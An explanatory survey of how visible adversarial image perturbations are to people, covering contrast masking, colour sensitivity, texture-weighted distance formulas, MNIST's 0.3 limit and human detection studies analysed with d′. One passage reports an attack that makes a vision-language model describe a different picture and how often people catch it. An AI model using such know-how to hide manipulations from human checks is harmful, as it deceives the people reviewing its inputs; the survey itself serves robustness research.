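A very faint texture can make a change easier to see. When the masker had a contrast of 0.4% and the same stripe width as the signal, observers could detect a signal about two and a half times fainter than on a plain screen. In the model, the response rises increasingly steeply at low contrasts, so a signal added to a weak pattern changes the response more than the same signal on a plain screen. With large stripe patterns, the benefit nearly disappeared when the widths differed by more than about 40%. An attacker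 therefore cannot rely on faint texture to hide a perturbation, since texture that matches the perturbation may make it more visible.

Unlike stripes, photographs contain detail at many scales and in many directions at once. In *Constrained sampling experiments reveal principles of detection in natural scenes*, Sebastian, Abrams and Geisler (2017) sorted patches of photographs by their brightness, their contrast and their similarity to a target pattern. People then looked for the target in patches drawn at random from one group at a time. The threshold for detecting the target rose roughly linearly with each property. The University of Texas at Austin's *New research could help humans see what nature hides* (2017) shows identical horizontal stripes that are easy to see on some backgrounds and hard to find on others.

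### Changes in colour

People see changes in colour differently from changes in brightness. In Wuerger and colleagues' experiments, sensitivity to red-green and yellow-violet patterns was highest for the broadest stripes and fell as the stripes became finer. Mullen found in 1985 that people could not make out colour stripes finer than 11 or 12 cycles per degree. Her observers were more sensitive to colour stripes than to brightness stripes below 0.5 cycles per degree, and less sensitive above it.

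At native size and 60 cm, noise that alternates from pixel to pixel has 20 cycles per degree, well past Mullen's limit. If it changes colour but not brightness, it should blend into an even tone. Enlarging the image twofold lowers this to 10 cycles per degree, where a strong colour difference may become visible. Broad colour patches are much riskier for an attacker because they are easier to see.

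Whether people see colour changes less well than brightness changes depends on how contrast is measured. Wuerger and colleagues measured it by how much a pattern changes the responses of the eye's three types of cone cell. They found that people were about ten times more sensitive to red-green patterns than to brightness patterns at 200 candelas per square metre, and they attribute part of the difference to this definition of contrast. The cones that respond most to red light and those that respond most to green light have heavily overlapping sensitivities, so even a strong red-green change on a screen produces only a small difference between their responses.

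Ordinary adversarial noise rarely changes colour alone, because each channel also contributes to brightness. On a standard screen, green supplies about 72% of white's light, red 21% and blue 7%. Starting from grey, a small change in blue alters the brightness about a tenth as much as an equal change in green. An attacker who lowers red must raise green by about 30% as much to keep the brightness constant. An attack with an L∞ limit usually moves all three channels by the full ε, in whichever directions increase the classifier's error, so most of its noise changes both brightness and colour. Some later attacks replace the pixel norms with a measure of colour difference.

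### A distance weighted by local texture

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) expressed masking as a formula in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*. To illustrate masking, they changed ten pixels by the same amount in two parts of a photograph. They found the changes hard to detect on a cluttered desk but noticeable on a black bag on the floor.

Their formula begins with the standard deviation (SD) of the pixel values in a small neighbourhood, for example a pixel and its eight neighbours:

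SD(xᵢ) = √( Σ (x_k − μ)² / 9 ),

where x_k runs over the nine values and μ is their average. The sensitivity of the pixel is

Sen(xᵢ) = 1 / SD(xᵢ),

and the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′ is the sum of each change δᵢ multiplied by the sensitivity at that pixel:

D(x′, x) = Σ δᵢ · Sen(xᵢ).

A change of 0.05 adds very different amounts to this distance depending on its surroundings.

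| Surroundings of the pixel | SD | Cost of a change of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly plain wall | 0.01 | 5 |
| Rough texture | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Straight edge between black and white | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Perfectly flat background | 0 | undefined |

The attack built on this formula repeatedly picks the 20 pixels that do the most to mislead the classifier relative to the distance they add under the formula, and changes each by 0.01. The perturbation therefore gathers in busy parts of the picture. Luo and colleagues judged the results nearly identical to the originals and less noticeable than those of three older attacks, but they relied on example images rather than tests with participants. Their attack also achieved the smallest distances by their own formula, which is expected because it was designed to keep that distance small.

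The formula fails on MNIST because most of a digit image is background at exactly 0, where SD is 0 and calculating the sensitivity means dividing by zero. The paper gives no rule for such pixels. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to SD, but the choice of constant would then largely determine the result. A change of 0.01 on the flat background would score 1 with a constant of 0.01 and 100 with a constant of 0.0001. Overexposed sky in a photograph can cause the same problem.

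The sum also grows with the size of the image. Suppose every value changes by 0.01 in surroundings with an SD of 0.1, so that each change adds 0.1 to the sum. If each colour channel counts separately, the total is 78 for an MNIST digit, 307 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and about 15,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Luo and colleagues set a limit of 70 for their later experiments because they had found that smaller distances did not attract much attention, but the same limit could not be used for larger images. The formula as printed also has a simpler flaw, which is that it adds the changes without taking their absolute values. Raising one pixel and lowering another by the same amount, in surroundings with the same SD, would give a distance of zero.

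Even without these flaws, 1/SD is only a rough model of masking. It implies that the smallest visible change is proportional to SD, so raising SD from 0.01 to 0.2 should hide a change 20 times as large. With Legge and Foley's exponent of 0.62, the factor would be only about 6.4, if SD can be used in place of the contrast of their stripes. Sebastian and colleagues' roughly linear result for photographs is closer to the formula, although a linear relationship need not be proportional, as the formula requires. The formula also leaves out the viewing distance and the scale of the perturbation. SD measured over a neighbourhood three pixels wide can capture fine texture but not whether many small changes together form a broad patch.

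### The contradictory comparison of digits and photographs

Luo and colleagues report smaller distances on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. However, they write that the MNIST distances are larger because digit images have large uniform backgrounds, which make their pixels more sensitive, and because their MNIST classifier was more accurate and therefore harder to fool.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
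| Luo and colleagues' own | 44.78 | 51.98 |
| JSMA, an older attack that changes few pixels by large amounts | 80.34 | 92.25 |

The CIFAR-10 distance is about 15% larger in both rows, so either Luo and colleagues' statement or the dataset labels must be wrong. The paper does not give enough information to tell which. Dividing by the number of pixels, 784 for a digit and 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, reverses the order. For their own attack, the distance per pixel is 0.057 on MNIST and 0.051 on CIFAR-10. This does not resolve the contradiction because their statement is about the totals, and the MNIST figures also depend on how they handled the flat background.

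The comparison would in any case be weak evidence of what people can see, because Luo and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded. Their distances, like Carlini and Wagner's, therefore partly measure how much change each classifier could withstand.

A perfectly flat area has no texture to mask a change, and Legge and Foley found much lower detection thresholds on a plain screen. Noise of a given contrast and scale should therefore be easier to notice on the background of a digit than on fur or foliage. This does not establish how much easier, or whether people can still read the digit.

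### Attacks that place changes in textured areas

*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) later tested the idea with people. It uses local entropy, a measure of how varied the grey values around a pixel are, to decide where to attack. Entropy separates texture from clean edges better than standard deviation (SD) does. In a block of nine pixels, a straight edge between black and white has a high SD but an entropy of only 0.9 bits, while nine different greys have 3.2 bits. Restricting an attack to fewer pixels usually means changing those pixels more, so the method makes larger changes but puts them where they are harder to see.

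The researchers altered ImageNet photographs with an ordinary multi-step attack and with a version that left low-entropy pixels unchanged. Participants briefly saw pairs of images side by side and said whether the two images were identical or different. They chose "identical" much more often for the entropy-based attack than for the ordinary one. They also almost always chose "identical" when the two images were the same, so they were not just reporting differences everywhere.

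Quan (2020), in *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, objects that Luo and colleagues' method treats all image features alike. Quan's measure multiplies the change at each pixel by 1 in smooth areas, 0.5 in textures and 0.3 on edges, then squares the results and averages them over the image. The same change therefore counts a quarter as much in texture as in a smooth area, and about a tenth as much on an edge. The measure avoids three faults of the earlier formula: its value on a flat background is finite, opposite changes cannot cancel, and the total does not grow merely because an image has more pixels. The weights are still fixed, so a pixel in faint texture gets the same weight as one in strong texture.

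Quan showed 21 volunteers 20 original photographs, each with two altered versions, one from an attack that minimised the new texture-weighted measure and one from an attack that minimised L2. The volunteers judged the texture-weighted version closer to the original in 52.1% of 420 responses and the L2 version closer in 16.9%, and could not decide in the other 31.0%. Quan reports that the two methods produced comparable L2 sizes, so the volunteers probably preferred the texture-weighted versions because of where the changes were. Quan suggests that some of the undecided responses involved photographs with so few edges and textures that the new measure worked almost like L2.

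## Why noise shows on digit images while the digits stay readable

Even faint noise stands out against the plain background of a digit image, yet the usual limit on changes to digits, 0.3, is nearly ten times the limit for small colour photographs. These facts are compatible because the 0.3 limit doesn't keep changes invisible. People can see the noise, but they can usually still read the digit.

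The amount of light from each pixel explains both effects. MNIST stores ink as 1 and background as 0, so a digit normally appears white on black. On a screen with γ = 2.2, raising a background pixel from 0 to 0.3 increases its light from almost nothing to about 7% of full white. The other background pixels stay at 0, so the raised pixels stand out against black with a contrast of about 97%. A stroke pixel that drops from 1 to 0.7 still emits about 46% of full white, more than six times as much as the brightest background pixel, so the digit stays readable.

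The noise is less obvious if the display shows black digits on white. The same change then dims background pixels from 100% of full light to 46%, a contrast of about 37%. According to Wuerger and colleagues' curve, pixel-level noise of this contrast is barely visible at native size from 60 cm but easy to see when the picture is enlarged.

### Ink and no ink

Goodfellow and colleagues argue in a footnote that, because MNIST's pixels are essentially "ink" or "no ink", a classifier should be able to handle perturbations "within a range of width 0.5". They add that people can read such images without difficulty, though they describe no experiment. A range of width 0.5 allows a change of 0.25 in either direction, which is the ε they used. The later standard of 0.3 needs a range of 0.6, slightly wider than the one in the footnote.

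The same reasoning still works at ε = 0.3, but with a smaller margin. A background pixel can rise from 0 to ε and a full-ink pixel can fall from 1 to 1 − ε, so the gap between them can shrink to 1 − 2ε. This minimum gap is 0.5 at ε = 0.25, 0.4 at 0.3, 0.2 at 0.4 and zero at 0.5. Below ε = 0.5, counting every value of 0.5 or more as ink recovers all the pixels that started at exactly 0 or 1.

The rule can fail for pixels that started out grey. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* that about 82% of MNIST's pixels are close to 0 and 8% are close to 1, while the rest are spread fairly evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. In a 784-pixel image, that is about 643 background pixels, 63 ink pixels and 78 greys, many of them along the softened edges of strokes. A change of 0.3 can carry a pixel across 0.5 only if it started between about 0.2 and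 0.8. If the greys are evenly spread, about 59 pixels per image fall in that range, or 7.5% of the total.

The table follows an invented row of eight pixels across a stroke. The attack tries to raise and lower alternate pixels by 0.3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempted change | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
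| Altered value | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Original after rounding at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered after rounding at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding removes the noise from the background and the middle of the stroke. Only the two grey edge pixels cross the threshold, which shifts the stroke one pixel to the left without changing its width. Such a shift would hardly matter to someone reading a digit 20 pixels tall.

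A photograph has no such gap. Neighbouring pixels in a dog's fur might have values of 0.46, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.51, and these small differences make it look like fur. A change of 8/255, or 0.03, is about as large as those differences, and a change of 0.3 would hide them. Rounding at 0.5 wouldn't help, because it would turn the fur into black and white blotches.

The pattern of the noise also affects whether a digit stays readable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and an attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They remark that a person would not see the attack's pattern as related to the difference between a 3 and a 7. Noise like this makes the picture less clean without suggesting another digit. A change of the same size in the shape of another digit's strokes is more likely to change which digit people see. In *Exploiting Excessive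 Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues report that some changes of this kind at ε = 0.3 led people to choose a different label.

### How classifiers use the gap

Adversarial training can lead a network to discover the rounding trick by itself. Mądry and colleagues inspected the digit network that they had trained at 0.3. Its first layer had 32 filters, each of which would normally combine a small neighbourhood of pixels, but the network used only three of them. Each of the three had a single nonzero weight, so it merely rescaled the image and then applied

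ReLU(αx − β),

where x is the pixel value, α and β are constants, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The output is zero until x exceeds β/α. If that threshold is at least 0.3, no permitted change to a pure background pixel can get through. The rest of the network therefore works from three copies of the digit, each cut off at a different brightness.

Mądry and colleagues also tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple attack fooled it on every test image. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 works much better. One likely reason is that a ReLU filter still passes on changes to pixels above its threshold, whereas rounding removes those too. Eykholt and colleagues added rounding to an ordinary network and raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 74.64% without adversarial training.

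In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches using a wide range of attacks and recorded the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack for each digit. Each median below is the perturbation size at which half of the digits had been misclassified.

| Network | Accuracy at L∞ of 0.3 | Median L∞ | Median L2 | Median pixels changed |
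|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Ordinary, with pixels rounded at 0.5 | 64% | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Mądry and colleagues' | 88% | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 |

Rounding alone gives the same median L∞ as adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network is more accurate at 0.3, but that is the limit it was trained for. Eykholt and colleagues report that its accuracy at 0.35 is 34.88%, compared with 87.13% for a network that combines adversarial training with rounding.

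The last column shows how narrow the protection is. Changing four pixels fooled Mądry and colleagues' network on half of the digits, while the ordinary network took more. An L0 limit allows a pixel to go from 0 to 1, which passes any threshold. The L2 results are also much weaker than they first appeared. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 above 5, but Schott and colleagues brought it down to 1.4 with an attack that doesn't use gradients. A threshold hinders gradient-based attacks because small changes to a background pixel don't affect the output, so the gradient there is zero.

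Rounding makes the classifier resistant to L∞ changes of nearly 0.5, but it can also hide changes that matter to people. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding at 0.5. This can happen if the extra strokes in the 4 have values just below 0.5, so that a person sees them as grey lines but rounding erases them before the image reaches the classifier.

Resistance at 0.3 on MNIST is therefore weak evidence of resistance on photographs. Mądry and colleagues' training method worked much less well on CIFAR-10, even with a perturbation limit about a tenth as large. Jacobsen and colleagues call MNIST a poor choice for testing defences because its values are nearly binary and its classes are mostly well separated. For traffic signs, Eykholt and colleagues replaced rounding with the sign's main colour, another feature that a small perturbation cannot easily change.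 This blocked more than 90% of attacks that tried to pass off a sign as one of a different colour, but it can't distinguish between two red signs.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, separated the effect of pixel values from the effect of the subject. They trained a network with a method that can prove an upper bound on the share of test images an attacker could get misclassified. The bound was 37.70% on ordinary MNIST and 3.00% after they rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. The rounded digits were just as readable, and by Eykholt and colleagues' count, only about a tenth of the pixels had been far from 0 or 1 before rounding. On CIFAR-10, the bound was higher than on either version of MNIST.

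They also moved the two datasets towards each other. They blurred MNIST digits and kept the brighter of the original and blurred values at each pixel, which surrounded the strokes with a grey halo. They made CIFAR-10 photographs more binary with the formula

x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

At p = 2 the photograph stays the same, and as p increases, every value moves towards 0 or 1. For example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.83 at p = 8. Networks trained in the ordinary way were about equally accurate on all the versions, but the resistance gained from adversarial training varied widely. Ding and colleagues retrained the network for each version, so unfamiliar images can't explain the difference. They tested several explanations, including the distance between classes, but didn't reach a definite answer.

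These experiments concern classifiers. Whether people can read a noisy digit is a separate matter, and two studies tested it.

### Two studies of people reading altered digits

The attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, known as JSMA, changes a few pixels by large amounts. The researchers recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

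| Images | Participants | Number of images | Seen as a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74 | 222 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 184, for this row and the next | 1,707, for this row and the next | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | | | not reported | 71% |
| Changes of varying strength | 203 | 5,355 | 96% | 95% |

The three groups add up to 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.

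The threshold of 14.29% is 112 of an image's 784 pixels. JSMA's successful attacks changed 32 pixels on average, so a typical attacked digit was well within the range that people could read. In the second and third rows, the attack raised each chosen pixel to full ink, the largest possible L∞ change for a pixel that starts at 0. Changing 112 pixels this way gives an L2 size of up to 10.6, compared with 8.4 for moving every pixel by 0.3. But the 90% accuracy figure also covers images with far fewer changed pixels, so accuracy at the threshold may have been lower.

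Where the changes fall matters as much as how many there are. Tramèr and colleagues needed only a few well-placed changes to turn a 3 into a 5, and Sharif and colleagues also edited digits so that people saw different ones. JSMA chooses pixels for their effect on the classifier, and often produces scattered specks that don't form a new stroke.

The last group saw digits with selected pixels raised or lowered by different amounts. Accuracy fell to about 90% when the changes were as large as possible in either direction. When the changes were no larger than 0.7, people did about as well as on the originals. That limit is more than twice the usual 0.3, but because the attack changed only selected pixels, the result doesn't show that people could read a digit with changes of 0.7 everywhere.

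All of these questions test for a changed label. The researchers never asked about the perturbation itself, yet the paper concludes that people "cannot perceive" it. They do mention an impression that lowering pixels was harder to see than raising them. That would make sense, since an attack can only lower pixels that contain some ink, which keeps all the noise off the flat background. Lowering pixels was also less effective, succeeding 64.7% of the time, compared with about 97% for raising them.

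Harding, Rajivan and colleagues, in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, ran one experiment with JSMA and another with Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack, which changes every pixel value by ε. Each experiment had 300 participants from Mechanical Turk, who completed 70 trials of each of three tasks with no time limit. In the classification task, they named a single digit. In the discrimination task, they said whether two images showed the same digit. In the similarity task, they rated how similar two images were, from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("identical").

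| Task | JSMA | Single-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Name an unaltered digit | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Name an altered digit | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Compare an altered digit with its original | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Compare an altered digit with a different digit | 99.7% | 94.8% |

Classification and discrimination both test for a changed label. In the discrimination task, a participant who saw heavy noise on one copy of a 4 was still right to answer "same". People did better at comparing digits than at naming them, but a guess is right half the time with two possible answers and about a tenth of the time with ten.

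The similarity task comes closer to testing for a noticeable difference. For JSMA images, the rating fell by about 0.02 points for each unit of total change (the L1 norm). Total change ranged from 14 to 100, so the most altered digits scored nearly two points lower than the least altered ones. Over the same range, the amount of change had no significant effect on how accurately people named or compared the digits. Harding and colleagues conclude that people notice the changes even when they name the digit correctly. But they didn't ask whether participants could see any difference at all, so the ratings don't give a just-noticeable difference. Neither study tested whether an image looked altered on its own.

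The 82.7% for the single-step attack comes from images that Harding and colleagues deliberately chose because they were the most heavily altered. Total change ranged from 78.4 to 313.6, which is 784 × 0.1 to 784 × 0.4, and the average of 296.1 corresponds to an ε of about 0.38. Most of these digits therefore had more noise than the usual limit of 0.3 allows. At 0.4, the dimmest full-ink pixel emits only about 2.4 times as much light as the brightest background pixel, compared with more than six times at 0.3. People would probably read digits more accurately at 0.3, but neither study reports a figure for noise of that size on every pixel.

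The total change in the single-step images was also more than five times the JSMA average of 54. The lower accuracy could come from the amount of noise, its spread over the whole picture, or both. Harding and colleagues mention both the amount and the spread. They also misquote the earlier study, giving its figures for unaltered digits, 97.4% and 95.3%, as results for altered ones. The correct figures for altered digits below the threshold are 95% and 90%.

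### Which property of MNIST makes the difference

MNIST images are grey, small and nearly binary, with a plain background and simple classes. Other datasets share some of these properties but have much smaller perturbation limits, so the shared properties alone don't explain MNIST's large limit.

Teymourian and colleagues provide a check on the role of greyscale by including TissueMNIST in their experiments. This dataset has grey images of human kidney cells in eight classes, at the same 28 by 28 pixels as MNIST. They used a perturbation limit of 8/255 for their other datasets but reduced it to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid accidentally altering the true label. The limit for MNIST digits is about 25 times the TissueMNIST limit.

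| Images | Pixels | Channels | Pixel values | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 28 × 28 | grey | mostly near 0 or 1 | 0.3 |
| Clothing in MNIST's format | 28 × 28 | grey | many greys on a black background | 8/255 (0.031) |
| TissueMNIST | 28 × 28 | grey | many greys | 3/255 (0.012) |
| PathMNIST, bowel tissue | 28 × 28 | colour | full range of colours | 8/255 (0.031) |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | colour | full range of colours | 8/255 (0.031) |

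Greyscale alone therefore can't explain a limit of 0.3. Low resolution can't explain it either, since every dataset in the table has tiny images. But researchers chose these limits, and Teymourian and colleagues report no test with people to support theirs of 3/255, so it reflects what they considered safe rather than a measurement of what viewers can see.

The plain background can't explain the larger limit for digits either. It makes noise easier to notice, so hiding the changes would require a smaller limit. The clothing pictures from *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* also have a plain background, but their limit is much smaller. A plain background does make the digit slightly easier to read, because it contains no other detail to confuse with the digit.

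The simplicity of the classes is harder to rule out as an explanation. The ten digits are familiar and easy to recognise from a few strokes. Other datasets can have classes that are harder to tell apart, and Teymourian and colleagues note that the classes in their two medical datasets are closer together than those in CIFAR-10. But the earlier comparison with SVHN's photographed house numbers suggested that the subject matters less than the black-and-white format. Ding and colleagues' rounding experiment also suggests this, because it changed the pixel values but not the classes.

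That leaves the nearly binary pixel values as the best explanation for why digits stay readable at 0.3. The simple classes probably help too. Most digits differ by whole strokes of full ink, which remain visible after a change of 0.3. If two symbols differed only in a few grey pixels at the edge of a stroke, the same change could erase the difference, even if the rest of the image were black and white.

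## How often people notice perturbations in colour photographs

Researchers studying altered digits mostly asked people to read them, while those studying colour photographs more often ask whether someone has altered the picture. For perturbations of up to 8/255, published results range from people noticing the alteration in about a quarter of the images to noticing it in more than four-fifths. The results vary partly because the pictures and attacks differ, and partly because researchers asked the question and counted the answers differently.

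### Hits, false alarms and d′

In a detection study, people see some altered images and some untouched ones. The hit rate H is the share of altered images they call altered, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of untouched images they call altered. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since someone who calls every image altered has a hit rate of 100%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, first tried using workers on Mechanical Turk. To check the workers' answers, they included pairs of identical images and pairs of totally different ones. Across 200 questionnaires, the workers called about half of each kind different, so their answers were close to random. Liu and colleagues then recruited computer science students instead.

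Psychologists combine the two rates into a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"). The model behind it, signal detection theory, assumes that each image gives the viewer an impression of oddness, which varies from image to image. For untouched images, these impressions form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For altered images, they form the same curve shifted upwards by d′. The viewer answers "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. A cautious viewer has a high cut-off, which lowers both hits and false alarms but doesn't change the distance between the curves. That distance is

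d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area below it. At a d′ of 0, the viewer can't tell altered images from untouched ones. With a neutral cut-off, halfway between the two curves, a d′ of 1 gives 69% correct answers and a d′ of 2 gives 84%.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, report both rates. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, alters a photograph so that a vision-language model, an AI system that can describe pictures, describes a different one. Ten groups of participants each labelled 50 images, of which 25 were altered. At a limit of 16/255, they flagged 42% of the altered images and correctly passed 98% of the untouched ones, so the false-alarm rate was 2%. This gives

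d′ = z(0.42) − z(0.02) = −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of their altered images pass a human check. That is correct for these participants, but they were very cautious, calling only 22% of the images altered when half of them were. With the same sensitivity (d′) and a neutral cut-off, they would have caught about 82% of the altered images and wrongly flagged about 18% of the untouched ones. This estimate depends heavily on the low false-alarm rate. If that rate had been 4% instead of 2%, d′ would fall to 1.55.

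At a perturbation size of 8/255, participants flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the untouched ones, for a d′ of 0.88. When the perturbations were fainter, they flagged fewer of the altered images and more of the untouched ones.

The score expected from guessing also depends on the test's design. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a test in which participants had up to ten seconds to say whether two images were completely identical. The researchers balanced the trials so that guessing, or favouring one answer, would give 50% on average. For perturbations of size 1 on the paper's own scale, accuracy was 51%, so people could barely see them, if at all.

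### With and without the original

Liu and colleagues compared three designs using the same datasets and attacks. In the first, students saw two images side by side, usually an original and its altered copy, and said whether they looked identical. About a tenth of the pairs were identical. In the second, students saw three unaltered images from the same dataset, then judged whether each of 20 other images looked benign or suspicious. The third was the same as the second but without the reference images. The researchers tested 20 attacks in 23 settings and collected 1,526 questionnaires with just over 30,000 judgements. The d′ column below is calculated from their two rates.

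| What the viewer had for comparison | Altered images flagged | Untouched images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| Three other untouched images | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |

The value for pairs is approximate, because the exact conversion depends on how people compare two images.

Students without any reference flagged more of the altered images than those with three reference images, but they also flagged nearly twice as many untouched images. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds of image apart, was lower. Liu and colleagues take the higher flagging rate for altered images as evidence against the claim that people who don't know the dataset are likely to miss them, but the rate was higher because these students were more suspicious of images in general.

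The averages also include attacks that paste a visible patch onto the picture, which students flagged about nine times in ten. For noise attacks on a classifier's inputs, most of them with a limit of 8/255, students flagged an average of 62.0% when they saw the image beside the original and 49.4% when they saw it with the three reference images. With the same false-alarm rates, these correspond to d′ values of about 1.9 and 1.1.

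Seeing the original helps people notice some kinds of change more than others. One attack applied an Instagram-style colour filter to the whole picture. Students flagged 98.6% of these pictures when they saw the originals alongside, but only 33% to 39% when they did not. A filtered photograph looks like an ordinary one, so people need the original to see that its colours have changed. Noise can look wrong by itself, so removing the original makes less difference.

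Students sometimes noticed even small perturbations. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, altered the images by a root-mean-square average of about 2/255 per value, while the usual multi-step attack, with a limit of 8/255, averaged about 6/255. When shown the Carlini–Wagner images beside their originals, students flagged 23.3% of them, compared with 5.2% of the identical pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that a limit of 8/255 across the whole image is too large to go unnoticed.

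### Birds, faces and human poses

For the study of bird photographs mentioned earlier, Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They first showed each person an untouched image and one perturbed at 8/255. They then showed another untouched image with one perturbed at only 1/255, to demonstrate that the difference could be hard to see. Each person then judged 50 images of 224 by 224 pixels, made up of ten photographs in five versions each: untouched, and perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

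People almost always missed the faintest perturbations. They spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka show the false-alarm rate only in a chart, so d′ can't be calculated precisely. With an 80% hit rate, d′ would be about 2.1 if people flagged 10% of the untouched images, and about 1.4 if they flagged 30%.

Two features of the design may have helped participants. Four of every five images were perturbed, so someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have been right 80% of the time. Participants didn't do that, since they missed the faintest perturbations, but a run of perturbed images may have made them readier to give that answer. They also saw each bird in all five versions. They never saw the original beside an altered version, but they could sometimes compare the two from memory.

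Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, studied perturbations added to photographs of a face so that an image generator can't learn to reproduce it. At each of three perturbation limits, 26 volunteers compared 30 originals side by side with their perturbed copies and said whether the perturbed image was the "first", the "second", or "both images are the same". The volunteers were right 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

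Xu and colleagues call the 35% chance level for a task with three answers, which assumes that people who saw no difference picked one of the three at random. The natural answer for those people was "the same", which was always wrong because every pair contained a perturbed image. If they all gave that answer, people spotted the perturbation in 35% of pairs. If they guessed between "first" and "second" instead, they would have been right half the time without seeing anything. The paper doesn't report how many people answered "the same", and the test had no identical pairs, so there is no false-alarm rate.

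The paper also converts these accuracies into z-scores of −0.39, 0.28 and 1.23, and takes the negative one to confirm that people couldn't see the perturbation at 4/255. But a negative z-score mainly reflects accuracy below 50%, so it doesn't settle how to interpret the wrong answers.

An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), collected ratings rather than detection rates. In it, 36 people rated 31 pairs of images from an attack on software that locates people's joints in photographs. The original was always on the left. A rating of 1 meant no visible difference, 2 a visible difference that wasn't annoying, and 3 an annoying one.

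| Limit | Average rating | Chance of seeing a difference, from the paper's fitted curve | Share of ratings above 1, from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.14 | 1% | 7–14% |
| 2/255 | 1.15 | 1% | 8–15% |
| 4/255 | 1.44 | 17% | 22–44% |
| 8/255 | 1.96 | 48% | 48–96% |
| 16/255 | 2.54 | 78% | 77–100% |
| 32/255 | 2.86 | 98% | 93–100% |

The third column comes from a bell curve that the researchers fitted to the ratings, which is a poor match for a three-value scale. Some of the resulting percentages are impossible. If people had seen a difference only 17% of the time at 4/255, the average rating could not have exceeded 1.35, even if they had chosen 3 every time they saw one. The last column gives the range of percentages that each average allows. At 8/255, for example, the range runs from 48%, if everyone who saw a difference chose 3, to 96%, if they all chose 2. The study also had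 only about five pairs per limit and included no identical pairs.

### Why the rates differ

The table puts the main results together. A dash means that the study did not report a rate for that limit.

| Study | Original beside the altered image | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka, birds | no | most | over 80% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 | no | – | 27.4% | 42% |
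| Liu and colleagues, noise attacks | no, but three other untouched images | – | 49.4% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, noise attacks | yes | – | 62.0% | – |
| Xu and colleagues, faces | yes | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* | yes | 22–44% | 48–96% | 77–100% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how readily people answered "altered". At 8/255, Liu and colleagues' students flagged 49.4% of the noise attacks when given reference images, nearly twice the rate in Zhao and colleagues' study. The d′ values are much closer, at 1.1 and 0.9. This comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues' false-alarm rate covers all their datasets and a few of their noise attacks had no fixed limit.

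However, caution can't explain the high rate for birds. A person with the d′ of 0.88 from Zhao and colleagues' images at 8/255 could reach a hit rate of 80% only by also flagging about 48% of the untouched images. Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed perturbations of 1/255, so they are unlikely to have flagged half of the untouched birds. They must have found the perturbations easier to see than Zhao and colleagues' participants did. The practice examples and repeated birds probably helped, but the attacks and photographs also differed between the studies.

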